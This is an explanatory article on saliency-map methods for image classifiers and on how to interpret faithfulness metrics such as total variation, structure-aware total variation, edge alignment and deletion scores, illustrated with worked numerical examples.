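# Smooth saliency maps and faithfulness: how to read total variation, edge alignment and deletion scores together

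## What is a saliency map, and what makes one faithful?

A saliency map, also called an attribution map, is an array of numbers, one for each pixel of an image, meant to show which parts of the image drove a model's output. People usually view it as a heatmap, with the important pixels bright and the rest dark. Developers use these maps to debug image classifiers. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) suggested that a doctor could use one to see which part of a medical image led to a network's recommendation.

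Such uses only make sense if the map is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model's output depends on. Faithfulness is hard to measure, so researchers report several scores. Some describe how the map looks, and others measure how the model's output changes when the marked pixels are removed. It isn't obvious how to read these scores together.

An image classifier computes a score for each class, such as "boat" or "horse", from an image's pixel values. It predicts the class with the highest score. A saliency map concerns one image and one score, so a photograph of a cat and a dog has a "cat" map and a "dog" map. Researchers often explain the raw score, or logit, instead of the probability that the network computes from all the logits, because the probability of "boat" also goes up when the scores of the other classes go down (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013, *Deep Inside Convolutional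 Networks*).

### How the main methods work

Simonyan and colleagues started with a score that is a linear function of the image, $S_c(I) = w_c^\top I + b_c$. In this case, the size of each weight shows how strongly the score responds to that pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels. The plain gradient map consists of the sizes of these derivatives. For a colour image, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel. The map takes a single backward pass through the network.

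A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss an input's importance where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a toy network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient map assigns no importance to the network's only input.

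Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, adds up gradients along a straight line from a baseline $x'$ (for images, usually all black) to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The integral is therefore one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. This is an instance of completeness, the property that a map's values add up to the change in the model's output between the baseline and the image:

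$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) makes explicit that completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of each value. A value of 0.2 stands for 0.2 units of score, whereas a gradient map offers little more than a ranking. But completeness is a weak guarantee of faithfulness, because almost any map, even a random one, will have the correct sum if it is multiplied by the right constant. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls the property necessary but not sufficient, since a map with the correct sum can still credit the wrong pixels. Completeness also applies only to the raw signed values. The sum is no longer meaningful after the map is rescaled or converted to absolute values for display.

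Integrated Gradients also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is black, $x_i - x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get zero attribution. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for any method that multiplies gradients by pixel values. If a classifier correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the map will never highlight the ball.

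SmoothGrad itself is a simple addition to other methods. One makes $n$ copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, computes a map $M_c$ for every copy and takes the average:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_k), \qquad g_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10–20% of the pixel range generally worked well and that using more than 50 noisy copies changed little. SmoothGrad averages the same pixel over many runs of the model, unlike blurring, which averages neighbouring pixels of a finished map.

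*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced Guided Backpropagation. The method backpropagates the gradient as usual, but sets negative gradient entries to zero at every ReLU unit (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*). The resulting maps are sharp and detailed, but they are no longer the derivative of the score.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, works on the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. That layer produces a stack of small grids $A^k$, each recording where in the image some learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to get a weight $\alpha_k^c$, adds up the weighted grids and drops whatever is negative:

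$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, which is then enlarged to the size of the image. It separates classes well. When Selvaraju and colleagues tested it on a photograph of a cat and a dog, it marked the cat for "tiger cat" and the dog for "boxer", whereas Guided Backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for the two classes.

### Why some maps are noisy and others smooth

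Plain gradient maps look speckled, with bright pixels scattered over the image, many of them nowhere near the object. Smilkov and colleagues considered two explanations. The speckle may be faithful, meaning that the network really does rely on scattered pixels. Or the derivative may change abruptly from one image to the next in ways that have little to do with the decision. This would be unsurprising in a network of ReLU units, since ordinary training doesn't force its derivatives to vary smoothly.

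Smilkov and colleagues had some evidence that the gradient jumps over short distances. They moved an image in a random direction, by so little that a person could not tell the final image from the original and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The derivatives for the pixel they tracked still changed a great deal. This suggests that the gradient at a single point is a poor summary of the network's behaviour nearby, which is the argument for averaging. It doesn't show that all of the speckle is meaningless, and they presented their account as a conjecture.

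Grad-CAM maps look smooth because they are enlarged from a coarse grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the last convolutional grid measures 14 by 14, so the map consists of 196 numbers. Bilinear interpolation stretches these over tens of thousands of pixels by filling the gaps between them with gradual transitions. The result would be smooth for any network with a grid of that size, whatever the network had learned.

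### Faithful to the model, or plausible to a person

Selvaraju and colleagues define faithfulness as a visualisation's ability to accurately explain the function the model learned. Plausibility is how right a map looks to a person, regardless of what the model does. The two are easy to confuse because a good classifier often relies on the object in the picture, in which case a faithful map is also plausible.

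*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of labelled photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small local patterns statistically and feeds the summary to a linear model. They performed fairly similarly on boats, with average precision of 77% for the network and 71% for the Fisher vector model. But the network relied on the boat's silhouette, while the Fisher vector model relied mostly on water in the lower part of the image. In a picture of a shipwreck on land, the network still detected evidence for "boat" in the wreck's outline, while the Fisher vector model detected strong evidence against "boat" and predicted "aeroplane".

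A neat map that traces the boat's hull and mast and leaves the water dark would be roughly right for the neural network but badly wrong for the Fisher vector model, which relies on the water. Most people would still accept it at once as an explanation of the prediction "boat". The map would then hide a flaw that an auditor would want to find, since the Fisher vector model may well fail on a boat sitting on a trailer.

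The image and the map are the same in both cases, and only the model differs. A score computed from the image and the map alone is therefore the same for both models, even though the map is faithful to only one of them.

The evidence about the water comes largely from heatmaps, so the example partly depends on trusting a saliency method. The same Fisher vector model provides a case with firmer support. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset carried a source tag, and the heatmaps suggested that the model relied on it. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, the model's evidence for "horse" weakened significantly, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse", a result that can be accepted without trusting a heatmap.

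Researchers have nonetheless often judged saliency maps by their plausibility. Smilkov and colleagues judged maps partly by visual coherence, for example whether the highlights fall on the object and not on the background. A perfectly faithful map for the classifier that recognizes boats by the water would fail that test. Measuring how much of a map falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object has the same problem, as Sundararajan and colleagues noted. Their own method highlighted the leaf under a butterfly, and the leaf may well have contributed to the prediction.

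### Why there is no answer key

For some functions, we can compare a saliency map with the true importance of every input. Zhang and colleagues checked their numerical procedure on a sum of sines, $f(x) = \sum_i \sin(x_i)$, with a baseline of zero. Each input acts separately in this function, so its exact contribution is $\sin(x_i)$. In an image classifier the pixels interact, so the "true" contribution of one pixel may not be well defined.

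Two attribution methods can satisfy completeness and still disagree, even on a function of two inputs. Suppose the output is $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits the whole rise to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley–Shubik method switches the inputs on one at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input one half. Under both methods the credits sum to 1, as completeness requires. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented Integrated Gradients, concede that preferring one method to the other seems somewhat subjective.

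The disagreement is large with real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that people should report a map with the choices behind it (the baseline, the path, what it means for a feature to be absent). This seems right, but some maps are still worse than others. A map of the horse classifier that leaves out the source tag is bad under any reasonable set of choices.

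Researchers have no known correct map to compare against, so they use proxies. Selvaraju and colleagues masked patches of each image, recorded how much the class score changed, and used the resulting map as a reference. Over 2,510 images, Grad-CAM's rank correlation with this reference was 0.254, against 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation, and they concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful. Both correlations are low, though, and a reference made from patches is coarse, which might favour a coarse map like Grad-CAM's. Coarseness can't fully explain the result, because a fine-grained combination of the two methods scored slightly higher than Grad-CAM, at 0.261.

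Later proxies fall into two groups. Structural measures score the map, alone or against the image, without running the model. Examples are total variation, which measures how much neighbouring values differ, and edge alignment, which measures whether the map changes where the image has edges. Removal tests, such as the deletion score, change the pixels the map marks as important and measure what happens to the model's output.

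Zhang and colleagues report scores from both families for their own method. They acknowledge that their smoothness measure can favour smooth maps that are not faithful, and that edge alignment does not measure causal relevance. The boat example shows that a smooth map can, in principle, look good on structure while being unfaithful. Experiments are needed to show how easily this happens and how well a map made without any access to the model can score.

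Smoothing can also raise the scores that researchers use to measure faithfulness, which is more worrying because these tests are supposed to catch unfaithful maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that this often happens, at least in ROAR, a test that removes the marked pixels, retrains the model and measures the loss of accuracy. They processed finished maps in ways that could not add any information about the model, and the scores often improved anyway. They attribute this to a bias towards blurry masks. A better score after smoothing therefore may not mean that the map is more faithful. SmoothGrad could pick up new information about the model because it runs the model again on every noisy copy of the input, but blurring a finished map cannot.

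## What do total variation and edge alignment measure?

Blurring makes a map smoother, and total variation (TV) is the usual way to measure smoothness. TV is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring values. For a map $\phi$ with value $\phi_{u,v}$ at row $u$ and column $v$,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\phi) = \sum_{u,v} s_{u,v}, \qquad s_{u,v} = |\phi_{u+1,v} - \phi_{u,v}| + |\phi_{u,v+1} - \phi_{u,v}|$$

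According to *Manipulation Mask Generator* (2023), Rudin, Osher and Fatemi introduced total variation to computer vision as a penalty for inverse problems, such as recovering a clean photograph from a noisy one.

A low TV means few ups and downs, whether the changes are gradual or sudden. The row 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a TV of 1, and so does the gradual row 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1. The row 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a TV of 5. In two dimensions, TV is also lower when pixels of similar value sit together. On a black map, one isolated white pixel adds 4 to the TV, because it differs from all four of its neighbours. Four scattered white pixels add 16, but the same four pixels in a two-by-two block add only 8.

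### Structure-aware total variation

TV counts every change in full, even one at the outline of an object, where a good map may well change. Zhang and colleagues therefore give each change a weight that depends on the image $I$ at the same place. They measure the strength of the image edge by $e_{u,v} = \|\nabla I_{u,v}\|_2$, which for a greyscale image is the square root of the two squared brightness differences, one down and one across. Structure-aware total variation (SATV) is then

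$$\mathrm{SATV}(\phi) = \sum_{u,v} s_{u,v}\, \exp(-\alpha\, e_{u,v}), \qquad \alpha = 10$$

Where the image is flat, $e$ is zero, the weight is 1 and the change counts in full. At a strong edge, the weight is close to zero and the change adds almost nothing to the score. The weighting is meant to penalise speckle where the image has no structure, such as in a clear sky, but not changes in the map at the edge of a wing. Lower is better, and a constant map scores 0, the best possible value.

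The constant $\alpha$ sets how strong an edge has to be before changes there become cheap. With $\alpha = 0$, SATV is plain TV. These are the weights for an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Edge strength | Weight at α = 1 | Weight at α = 10 | Weight at α = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.007 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.14 | below 0.00001 |
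| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.007 | below 0.00001 |

At $\alpha = 10$ the weight falls to one half at an edge strength of about 0.07, or 18 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Grass, fur and gravel easily vary that much from one pixel to the next. SATV therefore weights texture much like an edge, and speckle on a lawn raises SATV far less than the same speckle in the sky.

A value of $\alpha$ is meaningful only for a given pixel range, which Zhang and colleagues' definition does not specify. If the values run from 0 to 255, a difference of one step reduces the weight to 0.00005, so SATV counts almost nothing outside perfectly flat areas. The earlier *Defocus Map Estimation and Deblurring from a Single Dual-Pixel Image* (2021) uses a similar exponential weight for edge-aware smoothing, based on the spread of brightness in a three-by-three window, and states that its constant assumes intensities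 between 0 and 1. Its penalty also adds the unweighted variation to the weighted one, so changes at an edge still add to it, whereas they add almost nothing to SATV.

### The edge alignment score

SATV mixes up how much a map changes with where it changes. The edge alignment score (EAS) of Zhang and colleagues depends only on where. It is the average strength of the image edges, weighted by the size of the map's change at each pixel:

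$$\mathrm{EAS}(\phi, I) = \frac{\sum_{u,v} s_{u,v}\, e_{u,v}}{\sum_{u,v} s_{u,v} + 10^{-12}}$$

The numerator is large when big changes in the map fall on strong edges in the image. The denominator divides out the total amount of change, and the tiny constant prevents division by zero. Higher is better. The score penalises maps whose changes are spread over flat regions, as in a speckled gradient map. (It has nothing to do with the "edge alignment score" in *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026), which divides a change in model output among pairs of electrocardiogram leads.)

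EAS is a weighted average of edge strengths, so it can't exceed the strength of the strongest edge in the image. This maximum differs between images, so EAS shouldn't be read as a fraction of a perfect 1. In a greyscale image with values from 0 to 1, the maximum could be as high as $\sqrt{2}$, and in a foggy landscape it might be 0.1.

The score for a map with no alignment at all isn't zero either. Writing averages over pixels with a bar and ignoring the tiny constant, the formula becomes

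$$\mathrm{EAS} = \bar{e} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s, e)}{\bar{s}}$$

If the map changes by the same amount everywhere, the covariance is zero and EAS equals its chance level, $\bar{e}$, the image's mean edge strength. A map that brightens steadily from one corner to the opposite corner scores exactly $\bar{e}$, ignoring the borders, and a large map of random pixel values scores about the same. EAS therefore does not measure smoothness, since the first map is smooth and the second is noise.

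Suppose 10% of an image's pixels lie on edges of strength 0.5 and the rest of the image is flat. The chance level is the mean edge strength, 0.05. A map with half its changes on the edges gets an EAS of 0.25, five times chance. In a busier image where 40% of the pixels lie on such edges, the chance level is 0.2, so the same EAS is only 1.25 times chance. An EAS is hard to interpret without the mean edge strength of its image. Dividing the EAS by the mean edge strength gives a ratio that equals 1 at chance and doesn't change when someone rescales the pixel values or raises the contrast.

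A constant map has no changes, so its EAS is zero divided by $10^{-12}$, which is 0. It therefore gets the best possible SATV and the worst possible EAS. Adding one faint step on the strongest edge in the image raises the EAS to the highest value the image allows, while SATV stays close to zero, because EAS does not depend on the total size of the changes.

SATV and EAS also overlap. SATV divided by TV is the average of $\exp(-\alpha e)$ with the same weights that EAS uses to average $e$. Since the exponential is a convex function, Jensen's inequality gives

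$$\frac{\mathrm{SATV}}{\mathrm{TV}} \ge \exp(-\alpha\, \mathrm{EAS})$$

With $\alpha = 10$ and an EAS of 0.1, at least 37% of the map's total variation counts towards SATV. Good results on both scores are therefore weaker evidence than two independent good results. The ratio on the left is also useful by itself because it gives the share of the variation that SATV counts, regardless of the total amount.

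### Normalisation and image size

Multiplying a saliency map by 0.1 cuts its TV and SATV to a tenth but leaves its EAS unchanged. The map also looks the same on screen if the program stretches it to the full brightness range. TV and SATV values from two methods are therefore comparable only if both maps were normalised the same way. Zhang and colleagues normalise the map before computing SATV but don't give the formula.

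The way a map is normalized can change its SATV a lot. A common choice is to divide by the largest value. If a speckled map has values up to 1 and a single stray pixel with value 10, the division shrinks the rest of the speckle tenfold. SATV then falls to roughly a tenth of what it would be without the stray pixel, though the map is just as noisy. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) want to measure the noise and not its scale, so they subtract the map's mean and divide by its mean absolute value before they compute TV. This avoids most of the problem because a single stray pixel hardly affects the mean of tens of thousands of values.

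Taking absolute values can also lower TV. A map that alternates between −1 and +1 is as rough as a map can be, but its absolute values are all 1, so its TV drops to zero. The absolute values of two numbers are never further apart than the numbers themselves, so this step never raises TV or SATV. A method that reports unsigned values therefore has an advantage on both measures over one that reports signed values.

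TV and SATV are sums over pixels, so they depend on image size, and averaging them doesn't make different resolutions comparable. A white square 10 pixels wide on a 32-by-32 map has a TV of 40, or 0.039 per pixel. Enlarging the whole map to 256 by 256 raises the sum to 320 and lowers the mean to 0.005. For pixel-by-pixel noise generated separately at each size, the mean stays about the same and the sum rises 64-fold. Zhang and colleagues define SATV as a sum, but published values such as 0.073 for 32-by-32 images and 0.003 for 256-by-256 images look more like means. EAS is an average, but it also depends on resolution. In a larger version of the same photograph, a soft edge stretches over more pixels, so each difference between neighbours is smaller and the score falls.

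### Why people want smooth maps that follow edges

The simplest reason to want smooth maps is that they are easier to read. Herdt and colleagues wanted maps clear enough to pick out individual cell nuclei in tissue samples, which is hard when a grid of noise covers the picture. People also seem to trust smoother maps more. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) combined adversarial training, which exposes a network to images altered to mislead it, with smoothing of the network's internal feature maps. Participants in their 65-person study found the resulting saliency maps more sufficient and more trustworthy. This is good evidence of plausibility, though not of faithfulness.

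Another reason is the belief that speckle is an error to be removed. Some speckle does come from the convolutions that many networks use to shrink their internal grids. These move two pixels at a time, so they apply different weights to different pixels. Herdt and colleagues show that this alone can produce a checkerboard in the gradient, even when all the input values are identical. But the checkerboard is still the correct derivative of the network, and they suggest that some pixels may really count for more because of it. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still leaves open whether the speckle is faithful, a question Smilkov and colleagues raised.

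Experiments suggest that at least part of the speckle comes from the network. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trained networks that differed only in how sharply their ReLU units bend at zero. The sharper the bend, the more fine detail the plain gradient maps contained. This held on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten training runs for each dataset. They conclude that grainy gradients reflect a network's reliance on sharp, high-frequency changes in its input. If so, smoothing the map of such a network removes accurate information about the network, and a lower TV can't be taken to mean less error.

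The third motive is a prior belief that evidence lies in connected regions. Objects are connected, so a classifier that recognises a boat by its hull should depend on the whole hull rather than on scattered pixels. *Leveraging Local Structure for Improving Model Explanations* (2024) builds on this idea with a method that makes the values within an object more uniform. If the region also has a visible outline, the ideal map is uniform inside the region and changes at its boundary, which gives a low SATV and a high EAS.

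This guess is sensible for many classifiers but can be wrong for a particular one. Mehrpanah and colleagues note that ReLU networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. The guess about edges can be wrong even when the evidence is connected. For a white dog on snow, a faithful map may have to change where the image barely changes, and SATV would penalise it for this.

### Total variation as a penalty on learned masks

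Before TV served as a score for finished maps, researchers used it to help produce them. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, looked for the smallest part of an image whose removal makes the class score collapse. They learned a mask $m$ that is 1 where a pixel stays and 0 where a blurred version replaces it, by minimising

$$\lambda_1 \|1 - m\|_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[f_c(\Phi(x_0(\cdot - \tau), m))\big]$$

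The first term keeps the deleted area small. The last term is the class score after deletion, averaged over small random shifts $\tau$ of the image so that the mask can't depend on exact pixel positions. The middle term is a variant of TV. With the paper's setting of $\beta = 3$, a single jump of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, whereas ten steps of 0.1 in the same direction add only 0.01 in total. Ordinary TV adds 1 in both cases, so the variant favors soft transitions much more strongly.

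Fong and Vedaldi penalised total variation (TV) mainly to prevent artefacts, rather than to make the mask legible. An optimiser that may change any pixel tends to find patterns that confuse the network without removing the evidence. In one of their examples, the mask added swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it put sharp artefacts in the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. They reasoned that a mask with a simple, regular structure could not adapt to such quirks. But the settings they list for both failures already include a TV term, so the penalty alone isn't sufficient. They also learned the mask on a coarse 28-by-28 grid and enlarged it. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) still lists artefacts among the method's drawbacks, along with the need to balance several constants by hand.

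*Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) replaced the penalties with hard limits. The user fixes the mask's area, and the optimiser may only choose from sufficiently smooth masks. According to Sarpong and Commey, the advantage is no longer having to tune the weight on the mask's size. *Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (2025) still includes the TV penalty to suppress isolated pixels, and also requires that random changes outside the mask leave the prediction intact.

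All of these methods balance smoothness against a term computed by running the model. Minimising TV alone would produce a constant mask, so the class score is needed to make the mask highlight anything. A TV or SATV score on a finished map does not include a term that runs the model.

### Other structural measures

TV reveals little about how much of the image a map marks, since a map that is equally bright everywhere has a TV of zero. The complexity measure captures this by scaling a map's values to the range 0 to 1 and adding them up, and a lower total is better. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, point out that an all-zero map gets the best score, which is one reason they combine complexity with a removal test. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, dispute that lower is always better,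 since a map with few highlighted pixels isn't always the best one.

Entropy and the Gini index measure how unequally a map distributes its values. Entropy rises from zero when one pixel holds all the value to its maximum when all pixels are equal, while the Gini index falls from nearly 1 to zero. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, note that scrambling a map's pixels changes neither number, so neither can distinguish a compact blob from scattered dots. They also found the size of a compressed JPEG file inadequate, because it doesn't separate noise from fine detail. One remedy for the scrambling problem is to average the map over larger and larger blocks and recompute the index each time, since averaging evens out scattered dots sooner than a blob. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) reports entropy and Gini across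 scales this way. Maps from adversarially robust versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, changed more under the averaging than maps from the standard version.

In *Unpacking the Evaluators*, Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) sort maps into four types (region, boundary, spread and scatter) using two measures that need neither the image nor the model. One of these, the boundary mass ratio, is the share of a map's total value that lies on the rim of the area the map marks. It complements EAS, which measures alignment with edges in the image, because a map's value can lie entirely on that rim without following any edges in the image.

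Karagoz and colleagues' other measure, local entropy, is best understood as a measure of how evenly values are spread within parts of the map. They divide the map into patches, compute the entropy of the values in each and scale it so that the maximum is 1. They read low values as coherent and high values as scattered or noisy, but the formula doesn't always support this. A patch of equal values scores 1 although it is completely smooth, and a patch with a single active pixel scores 0, so a map of isolated dots can score as perfectly coherent.

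Frequency measures describe how fine the detail in a map is. Mehrpanah and colleagues decompose the map into waves, from broad to fine, and compute the expected frequency

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

where $S(\omega)$ is the power of the waves at frequency $\omega$. They also plot how quickly the power falls off towards the finest waves, and a slow fall means a grainy map. TV reduces all variation to one number, whereas the full spectrum can show whether it comes from broad shapes, mid-sized patterns or pixel noise. Like SATV, the expected frequency depends on the scale of the map unless one normalises the power first.

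Myana and colleagues borrowed two noise estimators from photography. The simpler one slides a three-by-three filter $S$ over a map $A$ of height $H$ and width $W$:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{36(H-2)(W-2)} \sum_{i,j} (A_{ij} * S)^2, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 & 1 \\ -2 & 4 & -2 \\ 1 & -2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The filter gives zero on a steady ramp and on any straight horizontal or vertical edge, so neither counts as noise, though both add to TV. The squares of its nine entries sum to 36, so dividing by 36 recovers the variance of independent pixel noise. The second estimator cuts the map into patches, removes the patterns that many patches share and treats the remaining variance as noise. Myana and colleagues report $-\log_{10}\sigma^2$ for both estimators, so a higher value means a cleaner map.

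By this standard, their own variant of Integrated Gradients beat the next-best method by 6.7 to 10.5 units on every ImageNet network they tested. But dividing a map by 1,000 also adds 6 units, so a gap this large is only meaningful if all the maps had the same scale. They caution that low noise doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and one of their experiments illustrates why. Raising their method's temperature setting spreads credit more evenly over the pixels. The noise score kept improving as the temperature rose, but scores on removal tests and on locating the object peaked at a temperature of about 3 and then got worse, as the maps became too uniform to separate informative pixels from uninformative ones.

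## What does a deletion score measure, and what does it miss?

Unlike the structural measures, a deletion score requires running the model. It measures how the output changes as the pixels that a map ranks highest are removed. If the model relies on those pixels, the output should fall quickly. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the score along with the insertion score, which adds pixels instead of removing them.

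### The procedure, step by step

1. Compute a saliency map for one image and one class, and sort the pixels from most to least important.
2. Replace the top few per cent of the pixels with a replacement value, such as black or a blurred copy of the image.
3. Run the model on the altered image and record its output for the class.
4. Replace the next batch as well, run the model again, and continue until nothing of the original is left.
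5. Plot the output against the fraction of pixels removed and take the area under the curve. Lower is better.

Insertion starts from the fully replaced image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area under the curve is better. Some researchers also delete the least important pixels first, as *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) describes, in which case the curve should fall slowly.

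Suppose an image has four patches and the model gives "boat" a probability of 0.9. Deleting the patches in one map's ranked order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The area under straight lines joining the five probabilities is 0.275. The reverse order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, for an area of 0.725.

The area is a weighted average of the model's outputs, which is how *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) formalises it. If $S_k$ is the set of pixels removed by step $k$, and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1,

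$$\mathrm{Del} = \sum_k w_k\, f(x_{\setminus S_k})$$

An area of 0.3 under the deletion curve is good if the model's output started at 0.95 but poor if it started at 0.35. Subtracting the area from the original output gives the average drop, which is easier to compare between images.

The formula also shows that deletion samples very little of the model's behaviour. A 14-by-14 map has $2^{196}$ possible sets of cells to remove, and deletion tries at most 197 of them, each containing the one before. This is a problem when pixels interact. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) objects that tests of this kind assume that features can be decoupled. For example, if a model outputs $\max(x_1, x_2)$, with both inputs at 1 and a replacement value of 0, removing either input alone changes nothing. The output goes 1, 1, 0 and the area is 0.75, whichever input is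 ranked first. With $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the output goes 1, 0, 0 and the area is 0.25, again for either ranking. Lower is better, so the best ranking for the first model scores worse than the worst ranking for the second, which makes deletion scores hard to compare across models.

### Choices that change the number

Two people can follow all five steps and still get different results, partly because they can change different numbers of pixels at a time. *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* (Walker, Simon and colleagues, 2024) describes the original procedure as changing $N$ pixels of an $N$-by-$N$ image at a time, or about 0.45% at 224 by 224. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) changes 1.8% at a time, and other studies change 5%. If two maps have the same top 5% of pixels but in a different order, changing 5% at a time won't show the difference.

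The deletion score of a signed map depends on where the ranking puts evidence against the class. Suppose three pixels contribute +3, −2 and +1 to a class score of 2, and removing a pixel removes its contribution. Ranking by signed value removes them in the order +3, +1, −2, so the score goes 2, −1, −2, 0 and the area under the curve is −0.67. Ranking by absolute value removes them in the order +3, −2, +1, so the score goes 2, −1, 1, 0 and the area is 0.33. *FRInGe* (2026) ranks each pixel by its largest absolute value across the colour channels. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues use signed values for some methods and absolute values for others, following each method's convention.

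The output can be a logit or a probability. Zhang and colleagues record the logit, and some of their areas exceed 1, which would be impossible with probabilities. The choice can affect whether deleting a region raises or lowers the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) shows a photograph in which a locomotive adds to the logit for "passenger car" but counts against that class once the explanation takes competing classes into account. Deleting the locomotive should therefore lower the logit but could raise the probability.

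One also has to choose between the predicted class and the true class, which differ whenever the model is wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept only images that the model classified correctly with confidence above 0.8. This avoids the choice, but it leaves out the model's errors, which auditors often most want explained.

Tied pixels also affect the deletion score, though they get less attention. Grad-CAM sets all negative values to exactly zero, so a large part of its map can be tied. Many sorting routines leave ties in storage order, so deletion removes the tied pixels row by row from the top. In a landscape, this removes the sky before the ground. For a constant map, the deletion score measures only the effect of deleting pixels in this order. Breaking ties at random and averaging the score over several orders solves the problem.

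### Only the ranking counts

The deletion score uses only the order of the map's values, not their sizes. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, illustrated this with a map from Score-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. They multiplied the map by various constants and then applied a softmax function, which preserves the order of the values. The four resulting maps range from diffuse to tightly focused but have the same deletion and insertion scores.

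Total variation, by contrast, depends heavily on the values. A 224-by-224 map of random numbers between 0 and 1 has a TV of about 33,000. Raising every value to a very high power and dividing by the largest result shrinks everything except the brightest pixel towards zero, so the TV falls towards 4. The deletion score doesn't change as long as no two values round to the same number. Anyone can therefore lower a map's TV without changing its deletion score, so a map that does well on both hasn't necessarily gained anything from being smooth.

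Gomez and colleagues proposed measuring how well a pixel's saliency value predicts the drop in the network's output when that pixel is removed. For six methods on a network that classifies birds, the correlation was between 0.31 and 0.57 for deletion and slightly negative for insertion. They caution that these methods were not designed to produce calibrated values. Even so, a pixel that is twice as bright as another in the saliency map is not necessarily twice as important.

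Myana and colleagues reported the same limit in November 2026. Across three ranking-based tests, their variant of Integrated Gradients led the next-best method by only 0.44% on average. It led by about 24% on locating the object, and it was about 47 times more stable when they perturbed the input slightly. They attribute the contrast to ranking-based tests being unable to detect such improvements.

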